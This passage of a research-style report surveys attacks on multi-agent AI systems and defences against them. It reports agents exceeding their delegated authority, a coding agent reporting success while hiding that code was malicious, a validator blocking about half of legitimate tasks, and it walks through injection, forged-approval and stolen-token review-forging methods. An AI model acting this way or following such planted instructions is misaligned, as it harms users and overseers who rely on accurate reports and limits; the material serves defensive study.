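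In the invented four-agent support system, stopping the intake agent from calling the handbook agent would leave three of the seven candidate escalations: labelling the ticket, reading other customers' payments and issuing a refund. The intake agent would lose access to help articles, but the company could give it a read-only search tool.

AppOmni acknowledges that separation does not stop an agent from following planted text. Separation only limits the damage to what that agent's team can do. This limit helps less when one job combines reading text from strangers with a dangerous action. A team that pays invoices has to read invoices and send money, so it contains everything the invoice attack needs.

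The list of permitted calls also has to be a fixed setting, because an orchestrator may let agents work outside their assigned jobs. In *The Show-Up Attack*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave a supervisor nine subagents with different jobs, one or more of them malicious. The malicious agent tried to join tasks outside its job, for instance by claiming a larger role or inventing records of past work. In the October 2026 results, attacks that relied only on the malicious agent's own messages succeeded on 85% of such tasks when every agent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and on 28% when every agent ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Warning the supervisor in its prompt and restricting communication gave only partial protection, which varied between models.

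An operator can only change the settings of its own agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that an organisation no longer controls every agent once it shares an environment with agents that others run. A ServiceNow customer could have blocked calls between the two agents in Costello's attack. In Unit 42's demonstration the attacker ran the research assistant, so the victim could only refuse to connect to it or limit what its own assistant would do in reply.

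### Bot accounts and triggers

Discovery settings don't affect agents that start each other through events, as the agents in adk-python do. Lisichkin recommends giving every agent its own narrowly limited identity and not attaching agents to human user accounts or to long-lived tokens with a collaborator's rights. If adk-bot had not been a collaborator, its comments would have failed the check on both paths.

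The same change would close the remaining route in the support system. If the intake agent used a bot account instead of a staff account, its refund label would no longer start the billing agent. With both changes, a customer's ticket could cause only a label and a reply, as the company intends, but staff would have to apply the label themselves for every customer owed a refund.

Lisichkin also wants a barrier wherever one agent can start a more privileged one. An attacker must not be able to open that barrier with planted text. Such text can control a comment's wording, so requiring a command in a comment is not enough. The type of account that posted the comment is better evidence that a person wrote it, as long as no agent posts from a person's account. But a coding agent may use its developer's login, so its comments look like the developer's. In that case, the barrier would have to require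 something the agent cannot supply, such as a confirmation on the developer's phone.

### Whether the receiving agent will refuse

Some calls between agents have to be allowed because the work depends on them. An operator might hope that the agent receiving such a call will notice and refuse an improper request.

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested this in July 2025 on 18 models running as agents with access to a command line. The researchers tried to get each model to install malware in three ways:

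| How the instruction arrived | Models that installed the malware at least once |
|---|---|
| The user asked directly | 17 of 18 |
| The agent looked up a document with hidden instructions | 15 of 18 |
| Another agent read the document and passed on the command | 18 of 18 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 resisted the document but installed the malware when another agent sent the command. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy.

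The results are weaker evidence for this than they look. The researchers tested each model up to 18 times and counted it as vulnerable if any attempt worked. The direct requests and the document also contained pushy instructions to act immediately or ignore what the model knew. An agent that received the command from another agent got only the command, so it had fewer warning signs. It may have complied because it trusted the other agent, because those warning signs were missing, or both.

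A further test supports giving agents narrow tools. The researchers replaced the command line with a tool for checking network connections and repeated the attack through another agent on three of the models. The attack failed each time because the receiving agent took only the network address from the request and ignored the rest. It worked again when the tool was a file-search program with an option to run commands.

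A model's refusals in direct conversation can be a poor guide to how it behaves in a group of agents. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025) describes attacks on AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT in which a web page disguised as an error message led the agents to a malicious file. The attack succeeded in 45% to 64% of runs on average, depending on the orchestrator. When users asked directly for the same kind of harmful program, GPT-4o refused 72% of the time and never ran it. The two Gemini 1.5 models never refused, and ran it in 37% and 41% of cases.

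In several of the CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote warnings beside it. It then reported success to the orchestrator without mentioning the danger, and the orchestrator told it to run the code.

Those models are now old, and more recent tests have looked at false claims of permission, which are closer to what a confused deputy receives. In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) gave coding agents a repair task they could not complete without editing a protected test file, then gave them a forged message saying that a person had authorised the edit. In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents false approval claims for actions such as paying an expense. The agents could not see whether a claim was true, but they could ask for verification instead of acting.

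| Model | False claim | Date | How often the model acted on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Permission to edit a protected file | September 2026 | 0 of 20 runs |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Permission to edit a protected file | September 2026 | 2 of 18 runs |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Permission to edit a protected file | September 2026 | 1 of 14 runs |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Unsigned approval | October 2026 | 0% |
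| Nemotron 3 Super | Unsigned approval | October 2026 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Unsigned approval | October 2026 | 98% |

The best models in these tests refused every time, which is a large improvement on 2025. But 20 runs without a failure are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 14%, even if the runs were independent. GPT-5.6 Sol complied in 2 of 7 runs when it had a full command line, and never when its tools were more limited. Telling the models that another agent had already edited the file did not lead any of them to do the same.

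A model that refuses unsigned claims may still fail to detect false ones. In a separate experiment, Zhu and colleagues presented approvals as coming from an authenticated agent with delegated authority. Claude then chose to act on false claims 33 to 42 percentage points more often, and the increase for true claims was similar. Giving more weight to an authenticated message is reasonable, but it can make a compromised agent with valid credentials more persuasive than an unauthenticated one.

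An agent can also protect a system by refusing too much. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* reports a September 2026 test of a validator, an agent that reviews tasks before another agent carries them out. The researchers planted a forged approval in a document that reached the validator as a summary. The validator, a Gemma 4 model, approved none of the unsafe tasks, but it also blocked about half of the legitimate ones. A filter that removed the forged approvals cut these wrong refusals to 7%, but the validator then approved 3 of 72 unsafe tasks. The validator seems to have reacted more to the suspicious claim than to the tasks themselves, and a less conspicuous forgery might have got through.

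Agents can accidentally make a forged authorisation harder to spot. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) found that agents often dropped the word "unverified" when they summarised or stored a claim that someone had authorised an action. DeepSeek-V4-Flash approved risky actions 98.5% of the time without the label and 6% of the time with it.

An orchestrator may also ignore a second agent that contradicts the bad advice. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of orchestrator and agent software, with one of four subagents given a risky goal. When another subagent contradicted the risky one, the orchestrator still acted on the risky advice in 72% of cases on average. In the September 2026 results, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 49% or 55% of cases, depending on the software. The rate covers only runs in which a contradiction arose, so systems with high rates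 sometimes caused little harm overall.

### Supervised tools and ServiceNow's reply

Since the receiving agent may comply, AppOmni recommends that a person approve its most powerful actions. On ServiceNow, tools that create, change or delete records, or that send email, should run in supervised mode, where the user reviews each action first. In Costello's attack, the administrator had asked an agent to categorise an incident, so a request to copy text from one ticket into another would have looked out of place.

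One system setting can cancel this protection. When it is on, any agent with at least one unsupervised tool runs all its tools unsupervised. The setting is off by default, so operators only need to confirm that nobody has changed it.

AppOmni also recommends monitoring agents by comparing the task a user gave with the tools the agents used, and it sells a product that does this. Monitoring can reveal an attack that got past human approval, but the alert may arrive after an agent has copied the record.

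ServiceNow has a reasonable case that the agents were behaving as intended. Discovery lets agents complete jobs that nobody planned as a workflow, and a customer knows better than ServiceNow which of its agents should work together. Customers could also have prevented the attack with existing settings. But the defaults connected the agents, so a customer had to know about the danger to avoid it.

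### Google's reply and the fabricated reviews

Google also relied on human approval when it declined to pay a reward for Lisichkin's first report on adk-python. Its reward panel agreed that a stolen token would let an attacker tamper with a pull request. But Google does not merge changes to the repository automatically after a bot's review, and the panel does not reward attacks that depend on deceiving the person who merges the change. Google still credited Lisichkin publicly and hardened the repository.

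Lisichkin partly agrees, and credits Google's human review requirements with keeping the attack from compromising the code. But the attack also targeted the records a maintainer relies on when deciding whether to merge. In adk-python, a collaborator looks at an outsider's change, labels it as needing review and asks a colleague to do the review. A project member then approves and merges it. Each person relies partly on what the previous one recorded on the change's page.

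In a test project, Lisichkin showed that an attacker with the stolen token could rewrite this whole trail, including the collaborator's comment. A setting in Google's repository also let GitHub's bot approve changes, so the forged review would carry GitHub's usual approval mark.

Google was right that a person still had to act. But the maintainer would see a change that a colleague and an automated reviewer had apparently approved, rather than having to judge whether unfamiliar code was safe. Lisichkin's attacker would also make some genuine contributions first to earn the project's trust. The demonstration shows that evidence of approval can be forged, but not how often the deception would work, because it did not test whether a real maintainer would have merged the code.

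To counter this, Lisichkin recommends requiring verified human review. A repository could be set to block a merge until someone other than the change's author approves it from their own account. The stolen token could not supply that approval because it acts as GitHub's bot, though the attacker could still mislead the reviewer with edited comments.

### How reliably people review agents' requests

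An approval prompt can mislead people even when nobody has tampered with it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Planted text leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file. The agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look right, but the prompt does not show what the file contains.

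In a study published in November 2026, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests of this general kind, half of them harmful. Hossain and colleagues divided the volunteers into four groups, which saw different amounts of information:

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
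| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

With an ordinary approval prompt, people approved more than half of the harmful requests. Giving them more information helped, but even with the best design they approved almost a quarter and took twice as long to decide. The difference between the last two designs could be due to chance.

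Real reviewers may well do worse than the volunteers in the study. Half of the requests were harmful, which gave the volunteers a reason to stay alert, and 12 decisions are too few to tire anyone. Someone who has approved hundreds of harmless requests will probably read the next one less carefully.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (April 2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to judge the action. Some cases involved both problems. Some users switched prompts off because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds in a session. These figures come only from people who reported damage, so they don't show how often automatic approval goes wrong.

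Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review under time pressure. According to the study, agents are designed to look for another way to finish a task after someone refuses permission. A refusal therefore has to prevent the result, not just block one command.

These findings favour asking rarely, and mainly before steps that nobody can undo. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should show whether an action is reversible. If reversibility decided when to ask, Maria's agents could draft a payment without asking but would need her approval to send it. The prompt would have to show the recipient and that the request came from an invoice, since "Pay 4,800 euros?" alone might look like ordinary business.

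Operators can also require approval for a whole plan instead of each step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) gives the example of Devin, a coding agent that asks its user to approve a plan and later to review the finished code. This interrupts the user less often, but approving the plan protects the user only if software stops the agent from departing from it.

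Agents also tend to behave better when they consult the user. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, ran agents on 286 tasks in which they could do more than the user had asked. In the October 2026 results, agents exceeded their instructions in 14.0% of runs where they consulted the user before finishing, and in 21.6% of the others. The experiment did not establish that consulting caused the difference. The simulated user also refused every improper proposal, whereas the volunteers who reviewed approval prompts did not.

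## Which scheme would have stopped which attack

Supporters of the four defences disagree first about whether a check should examine the authority of the user who started the task, the agent that acts, or whoever wrote the text that prompted the action.

### Whose authority should count

Checking the acting agent's authority isn't enough to stop a confused-deputy attack, because the agent always has permission for the action it is tricked into taking. The check still usefully limits what a hijacked agent can do. For example, it stops a hijacked mail agent from paying anyone directly.

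Access checks have to take the user's authority into account, or an employee could read everyone's salary by asking an agent. But a user's rights usually go far beyond what the task requires. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) distinguishes what a system permits an agent to do from what someone has delegated to it. With no defence, three models took permitted but undelegated actions in 3, 24 and 27 of 40 cases. A monitor that enforced the delegation cut all three figures to zero. The paper calls this a sanity check, because the monitor refuses exactly the actions that the test counts.

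Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, would also count the content author's authority. Their rule allows an action only if everyone who influenced it may perform it. If *X* is the set of people and agents whose information reached the action, then

Permitted(*X*) = the actions that every member of *X* may perform.

Adding a member to *X* can only shrink this set. In the paper's example, Ava asks an agent to update a customer record with a status from Ben's report. The update goes ahead only if both Ava and Ben are allowed to update that record.

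This rule stops the planted invoice, because the sender has no right to spend the company's money. It also stops Maria from paying her rent once the agent has read any invoice. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt suggest planning the order of work so that the agent pays the rent before reading invoices, but that doesn't help when a payment depends on an invoice. They make no claim about how much legitimate work the rule would still allow, and their runs on the AgentDojo benchmark only involved reading data.

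A supplier can state what it is owed without any authority, and a recipe website can set an oven temperature, but either would need authority to make a decision that belongs to the user. In an example from the March 2026 framework by Siu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to order ingredients, and the recipe contains an instruction to use a particular payment card. The user asked for the ingredients to be ordered, but the website has no authority to choose the card.

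The best rule therefore starts with what the user is entitled to have done, including anything the company lets agents do for that user, such as issuing a refund the company owes. It then narrows this to what the user chose for the task. The content author's authority matters when the author's words decide something the user did not delegate.

### The four defences against the recorded attacks

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes how an attacker used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to reach Bankrbot, a bot with direct access to a cryptocurrency wallet. The attacker first sent Grok's wallet a digital membership token that raised Grok's permissions, then asked Grok to decode a message in Morse code. The message contained a transfer instruction, which Grok passed to Bankrbot. Bankrbot then sent the attacker tokens worth about $150,000.

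Each entry in the table assumes that the operator has set up the defence competently and uses no other. Every entry is an inference except the one marked "tested".

| Attack | User's identity at every hop | Permissions that only shrink | Tracking whose words caused the action | Fewer connections and human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow ticket | No: the administrator may open both tickets | Yes, if the grant covers only the one ticket | Yes: a stranger's ticket prompted the edit | Yes: separate teams prevent the recruitment, and the administrator could refuse the edit |
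| adk-python, pull request | Only if the outsider's identity survives the comment | Only if starting the Gemini agent needs its own permission, since commenting was part of the triage job | Only if the label survives the comment | Yes: without collaborator rank, the bot fails at the gate |
| adk-python, issue | Only if the outsider's identity survives the comment | Only if starting the fix agent needs its own permission | Only if the label covers the decision to comment, since the command was a fixed phrase | Yes: the bot fails at the gate here too |
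| Smart lock | No: the homeowner may unlock the door | Yes, if the lock agent has no standing access, since a search needs no right to unlock | Yes (tested): SEAgent blocked the request | Yes: the search agent has no need to reach the lock |
| Coding agents' settings | No: the developer may edit both agents' settings | Yes, if the grant leaves out settings files | Yes, if the rule covers writing to settings files | Partly: the agents never call each other, but the developer could refuse the change |
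| Session smuggling | No: the user may buy shares | Yes: a request for news needs no right to buy | Yes: the research assistant's words prompted the purchase | Partly: the news requires the connection, but the user could refuse the purchase |
| Bankrbot transfer | Only if Bankrbot learns that the attacker was behind Grok's request | Only if a grant for the task sets the limit, since the attacker had raised the account's permissions | Only if the label survives the decoding | Yes, if a person must approve large transfers |

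The tested entry comes from *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, which introduces both the attack and the defence. The broker in *Delegation Without Trust* also blocked a confused deputy, but the paper used its own scripted attack, so the table leaves that result out. The entries that rely on human approval mean only that a person would have a chance to refuse. In the November 2026 study of approval prompts, volunteers approved between a quarter and a half of harmful requests.

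Passing the user's identity along the chain looks like the weakest scheme, partly because of which attacks researchers have recorded. It fails in the four cases where an authorized user started the task, but could help in the three where the attacker started it. None of the seven involves an employee simply asking for salary data they aren't allowed to see, which checking the employee's identity would directly address.

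### An administrator's rights and a bot's comment

In the ServiceNow attack, the access rules already checked the administrator's rights, so an on-behalf-of token would have added the agent's name to the log without changing the access decision.

If the administrator's request had instead produced a grant only to read the attacker's ticket and set its category, the attack would have failed when any agent tried to read a second ticket, which the attack requires. The grant has to name the ticket. If it allowed the agent to read incidents in general, the agent could fetch the restricted text, and only the limit on what it may write could stop the attack.

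Some legitimate tasks need broader permissions. If the administrator asks the agent to find related incidents and summarise them in the ticket, the agent must be able to read other tickets and write to this one. The attack then needs only permissions the agent already has, so narrowing permissions between agents will not stop it.

A check on the ticket author's rights would have helped even then, because the platform's access rules already barred the author's account from the restricted ticket. In Conflux, a separate rule about who may see what would have to block access, because the paper's main theorem covers actions with outside effects, not leaks.

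The adk-python gate checked adk-bot's account, but adk-bot was repeating an outsider's words. The outsider's identity was lost when the triage agent turned the pull request into a comment. A token or task grant would have been lost at the same point, because a GitHub comment carries neither and the Gemini workflow started with its own token.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt call a record of authorship "no-laundering" if a new text's listed authors always include everyone listed as an author of its source texts. GitHub's record failed this condition because it listed only adk-bot. A record that met the condition would also have listed the outsider, and the gate would have refused the request because outsiders may not start the Gemini agent.

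On the second path, the comment was a fixed command that contained none of the outsider's words, so the record would also have to include text that influenced the decision to post it. The Conflux theorem assumes a record this complete, but the paper does not show how to build one. Removing adk-bot's collaborator rank works without such a record, but only where the bot has no legitimate reason to start the second agent.

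### Paying the invoices that are due

As an example of misuse inside a grant, suppose that instead of asking for a summary, Maria tells the orchestrator to pay the invoices that are due. An attacker sends a forged invoice for 4,800 euros, with a plausible company name and the attacker's account number. The invoice contains no instruction to an AI, so a filter for planted instructions won't catch it.

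Maria may pay up to 10,000 euros, so a check on her identity passes. The task grant must now include payments. It can't list the accounts to pay, because Maria didn't name any and the orchestrator hasn't read the invoices yet. The proof by Tran-Truong and colleagues about secrets in public comments applies here too. A monitor that receives only the agent, the purpose, the operation and the limit can't distinguish a forged invoice from a real one.

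A strict provenance rule would stop the payment because the account number came from an outsider, but it would also stop every legitimate payment for the same reason.

*The LLMbda Calculus* gives a measure of this cost. Its researchers ran CaMeL, the system that fixes its plan before reading untrusted text, on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. They did this with and without its data-flow policies:

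| Model | Honest tasks completed, policies off | Honest tasks completed, policies on | Successful attacks, policies off | Successful attacks, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 18 of 48 | 1 of 240 | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 18 of 48 | 4 of 382 | 0 of 357 |

The attack columns count only runs that finished. The policies prevented very few attacks because CaMeL's fixed plan blocked most of them even without the policies. The policies also stopped almost half of the legitimate work, although the exact loss is uncertain because there were only 16 different tasks.

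The same researchers built an agent, Randori, that can relax the rule by declaring a particular outside value acceptable while it writes its plan, before it reads anything untrusted. With GPT-5.2, it completed 36 of 48 honest tasks. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacked runs succeeded. Both were the payment problem, in which the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions, and the attacker had replaced the file with a false payment request. Barring such declarations blocks this attack but also makes three of the honest tasks impossible. CaMeL's original evaluation recorded the same attack as a success and put it outside the system's threat model.

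Other designs try to relax the rule more selectively. *Environment Steering* (2026) requires the recipient's account to appear in a bill the agent fetched, then has a model check whether someone planted the account through an injected instruction. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) allows a payment if the user asked for it and the file simply describes a bill and contains no commands. Both rules would stop an agent from paying an account it made up, and both should catch an invoice that contains commands. A forged invoice that looks like an ordinary bill would meet the written conditions of both.

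In *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the bank works out from the user's own words which call to expect. If a user asks to pay a quarter of a credit-card balance, and the card company reports a balance of $1,200 in a signed message, the bank accepts a payment of $300 to that company. It queries a payment of $301, or a payment to anyone else. In the paper's tests, the scheme accepted all 100 honest tasks and queried all 634 improper calls.

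When a value has to come from a file, however, the bank has no expected value to compare it with, so it asks the user. On Maria's task, it would ask about every invoice that arrives as a document. The method works better if a company system the bank can trust stores and signs the invoice details, but then the payment's safety depends on who can register an invoice there.

### What a list of known payees adds

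In Maria's case, the payment system needs to check whether the company owes money to the holder of that account. It can't do this from her permissions or the invoice, so it needs an independent source. The simplest is a list of suppliers' account numbers that the agents can't edit.

*Provable Authority* (2026) gives an example of such a design. A company gives an agent a list of approved vendors and payment limits. The agent can pay a routine $3,800 invoice from an established vendor, but a proposal to pay $50,000 to a new vendor goes to a person.

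The next table applies several checks to four invoices, all under Maria's limit. Its results are also inferences. A purchase order is the company's own record of what it agreed to buy and at what price.

| Check | Honest, known supplier | Honest, new supplier | Forged, attacker's account | Inflated, known supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria's limit | Paid | Paid | Paid | Paid |
| Task grant that allows payments | Paid | Paid | Paid | Paid |
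| Strict provenance rule | Refused | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| List of known accounts | Paid | Sent to a person | Sent to a person | Paid |
| List of known accounts and a matching purchase order | Paid | Sent to a person | Sent to a person | Sent to a person |

The list of approved accounts lets routine payments through, so the user only has to review payments to unfamiliar accounts. It must match account numbers, because a forger can copy a supplier's name. Whoever reviews a new account also needs to confirm it without relying on the invoice, for example by calling a telephone number already on file. Otherwise the attacker only has to get past one approval prompt.

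*GreyZone* (2026) includes a test that shows where the list helps most. In its banking application, a note in an invoice tries to redirect a payment from the real vendor to someone called Alice. The application reads the vendor from a registered invoice, so a list would expose the change. In the run the paper describes, the assistant asked the user to confirm before it submitted the payment, as its system prompt required. A hijacked agent could ignore that instruction, whereas a check inside the payment system would still apply.

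A payment protocol also has to fail safely when the payee restriction is missing. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) analyses the Agent Payments Protocol, in which a user signs a statement of what an agent may buy. In one attack, a dishonest merchant's quote leaves out the payee and gives a price range of 50 to 80 dollars for a 50-dollar camera. The software then produces a permission that doesn't restrict who receives the money. The paper recommends that the signing screen show the exact maximum and state plainly when there is no payee restriction.

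If Maria names an account herself, as with the rent, the permission should come from her own words. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) tested what happens when software replaces a long conversation with a summary. The user had given the landlord's account, and an attacker's notice contained a different one. A payment policy generated from the user's words never allowed the attacker's account, but one generated from the summary allowed it in 290 of 320 cases because the summary listed both accounts side by side.

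Limits on payees and amounts also work no matter why an agent pays. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* also reports that an agent called Lobstar Wilde sent a stranger tokens that its operator estimated were worth about $450,000, when the stranger had asked for about $320. The operator describes this as an error. A cap would have stopped it, just as one could have stopped the Bankrbot transfer.

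### Two formal treatments

The March 2026 framework by Siu and colleagues defines a confused deputy by comparing the user's permissions with the agent's. This definition covers attacks in which a user gets the agent to do something the user isn't permitted to do. When the attacker is instead someone who wrote content the agent reads, the framework usually classifies the attack as indirect prompt injection, which requires an unauthenticated source.

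The ServiceNow attack doesn't fit either definition well. The administrator had permission, so it was not a confused-deputy attack in this sense. The ticket's author was a registered user. If that person was logged in at the time, the source was authenticated, so the attack was not indirect injection either.

The framework's overall test for a secure action would still reject the attack. The test has four parts:

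secure = *T* and *A* and (*S* or *A*) and *D*.

*T* means the work so far fits the user's task, *A* means this action serves the task, *S* means the instructions came from authenticated sources, and *D* means information flows only where permissions allow. Copying a restricted ticket does not help categorise another one, so *A* fails.

However, the formula is flawed because *S* never affects the result. The formula already requires *A*, so the part in brackets is always true when the rest holds. The paper says that all four parts are necessary and uses the recipe website's choice of payment card to show why *S* is needed. But paying for ingredients serves the task, so the formula would accept the website's card unless *D* forbade it. To forbid it, *D* would have to distinguish the card number from the ingredient list, which comes from the same page.

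Without *S*, the test depends largely on knowing whether each action serves the user's task. Siu and colleagues treat this knowledge as an oracle, an ideal function that real systems can only approximate. Judging the forged invoice correctly would require knowing that the company owes the sender nothing.

Gallo's Proof-of-Continuity, from July 2026, starts from the claim that possessing a token does not show that its use continues the original request. Suppose the payments agent holds a valid token for Maria's rent while a separate task summarises her invoices. A planted demand reaches the agent through the summary, and the agent pays it with the rent token. If the token does not name the landlord, Gallo is right that checking only the token and the operation can't distinguish the two payments, even if the token is narrow and unforgeable.

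The proposed remedy attaches authority to a chain of steps. The user selects a set of permissions *C*₀ at the start. Each later step must prove that it follows from the one before, and its permissions must stay within the previous set:

*C*ₙ ⊆ … ⊆ *C*₁ ⊆ *C*₀.

The agent can't use the rent token for the summary, because that permission belongs to another chain. Gallo also proves that no system can combine checks that ignore the chain, agents that hold their own authority alongside the user's, and safety from confused deputies. Since services need some authority of their own, Gallo makes the checks take the chain into account.

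The model prevents both variants as long as the harmful action lies outside *C*₀. An employee can't select a right to salary data that they don't have, and a user who asks for a summary doesn't select the right to pay. If *C*₀ contains everything an administrator may do, the ServiceNow attack is a valid continuation. Paying the forged invoice is also a valid continuation when Maria asks for the due invoices to be paid, because the payment follows from her request and stays within the permissions she chose.

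Gallo proves that a confused deputy is impossible in a valid chain. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since a valid chain is one in which no step exceeds *C*₀. In practice, the software must recognise which chain an action belongs to, a problem Gallo leaves to other work. Gallo acknowledges that an agent under an attacker's influence could treat an action caused by a request as one it started itself. The adk-python attacks worked in much this way. The triage agent's comment began a new chain with adk-bot as its apparent origin, and no step in that chain had to exceed its initial permissions.

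### The experiment that would decide it

Most of the entries in the first table are inferences because nobody has run the same attacks and the same honest tasks against all four defences. The closest study is the one by Tran-Truong and colleagues, who compared five treatments on complete workflows with scripted agents, in 450 runs:

| Treatment | Attacked workflows that leaked | Honest tasks completed |
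|---|---|---|
| No defence | 73% | 100% |
| Fixed list of destinations | 20% | 100% |
| Labels on data | 20% | 100% |
| Filter that blocks any message containing the secret | 0% | 20% |
| DelegateGuard | 20% | 100% |

No treatment stopped every leak while letting all the legitimate work through. The study measured leaks but not payments, and it did not test on-behalf-of tokens or human approval. The same team built every treatment, so the competing schemes may have been weaker than versions built by their own developers.

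Two other papers show how to make such a comparison fairer. *PACE* (2026) tests defences from five families, including CaMeL, on three models. It froze the policies before the final runs and discarded any run in which a defence's required check didn't work. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran AgentCap and a rival, Progent, on the same 949 attacks, after restoring two attack tasks that Progent's released code had disabled.

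An experiment to settle this would rebuild the seven recorded attacks and add the salary request and the forged invoice. Each attack would be paired with a legitimate request that needs similar permissions, such as a real invoice from a new supplier. Researchers would run every pair against each defence alone and in combination, first with scripts in place of the models and then with several current models. They should record whether each attack succeeded and, if not, where it stopped. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* measures compromise at the attacked agent because a later check can hide an earlier agent's compromise.

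Tests of human approval need real reviewers, who should see the attacks scattered among many harmless requests. The results should include how often each defence interrupted the reviewers, since a system could stop every attack by asking them to approve every request.

The people who write the task grants and provenance labels must not know the attacks in advance. Otherwise they could leave out exactly the permission each attack needs, which would make narrow grants look more effective than they are. If grants written without that knowledge still stopped most of the attacks and allowed the matching legitimate requests, operators would have good reason to start with narrow grants. If the writers kept allowing too much, the payee lists, provenance rules and human reviewers would have to stop more of the attacks.

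## Whether narrow permissions can be written and enforced in practice

Writing a narrow permission requires predicting what a task will need. This is easy if Maria asks her agents to pay the office rent to an account she names. It is much harder if she asks them to deal with this week's mail, because the agents can't choose their steps until they have read it. Engineers disagree about whether anyone can write the right permissions before an agent has a plan, and about whether current software would enforce them.

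### Grants that are too wide or too narrow

The extra outside destination that let 30 of 45 attacks past DelegateGuard was one of several mistakes that Tran-Truong and colleagues put into its first grant. They ran the same attacks and 45 honest tasks with each mistake:

| Mistake in the grant | Attacks that succeeded | Honest tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| An extra outside destination | 30 | 0 |
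| Extra data labels, an unused operation or extra delegation depth | 0 | 0 |
| No permission to transmit | 0 | 45 |
| A data label that doesn't match the grant | 0 | 45 |
| A purpose that is too broad | 0 | 45 |

Attacks succeeded only when the grant mistakenly included an extra outside destination, which caused no errors in the honest tasks. Developers will probably notice on the first day if a grant is too narrow, but they may never notice if it is too wide. If developers fix permission errors as they appear, grants will tend to widen over time.

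Agents also tend to use more privilege than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a study of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time. Granting an agent whatever tools it picks would therefore not reliably keep its permissions narrow.

A task may not have a single narrowest permission that suffices, a problem that *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines. Suppose an agent needs the total that one supplier charged last month and could find it in either the mailbox or the accounting system. Neither permission includes the other, so someone has to decide which is less dangerous.

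A grant can also widen without anyone editing it. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an agent that was approved to read a calendar and later gains access to email or payments. They recommend a fresh approval whenever an agent's tools change.

These difficulties already affect which agents companies use. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, many agent systems never get past the experimental stage because risk assessors won't approve a system whose possible activities nobody can list. The usual solution is to restrict the agent until it fits a conventional assessment, which limits it to narrower, more procedural jobs.

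### Deriving permissions from the task

Several systems try to write the grant automatically. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a language model write a policy for each task and update it as the agent works. The policy lists the tools the agent may call and the arguments it may use, and software outside the model blocks every other call. Their example runs as follows:

1. A user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
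2. The list asks for a summary of the user's recent emails, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes permission to read email, look up the account and post to Slack.
3. The agent finds the account name, and the model limits posting to that account.
4. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If this fools the model, it proposes permission to send email.

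Progent applies an update automatically if it only narrows the policy, as in step 3. Expansions, as in steps 2 and 4, need approval. To tell them apart, Progent uses a solver, a program that can determine whether any tool call satisfies one set of conditions but not another. If Allowed(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* permits, then a change from *P* to *P*′ is a narrowing when

Allowed(*P*′) ⊆ Allowed(*P*).

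Progent guarantees that, without approval, permissions can only shrink. The paper's overview describes an update as an expansion if it produces a strictly larger set of permissions, and as a narrowing otherwise. That definition counts an update that removes one permission and adds another as a narrowing, even though it grants something new. For the guarantee to hold, the software must send such updates for approval too.

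The main results, as the share of attacks that succeeded, were:

| Test | Agent's model | No defence | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo | Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| AgentDojo | Meta-SecAlign-70B | 4.8% | 0.3% |
| ASB, attacks in ten agent scenarios | GPT-4o | 70.3% | 3.9% |

With GPT-4o, the agents completed about as many ordinary tasks with Progent as without it. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Hand-written rules stopped those attacks too, but the people who wrote the rules knew which tools to trust.

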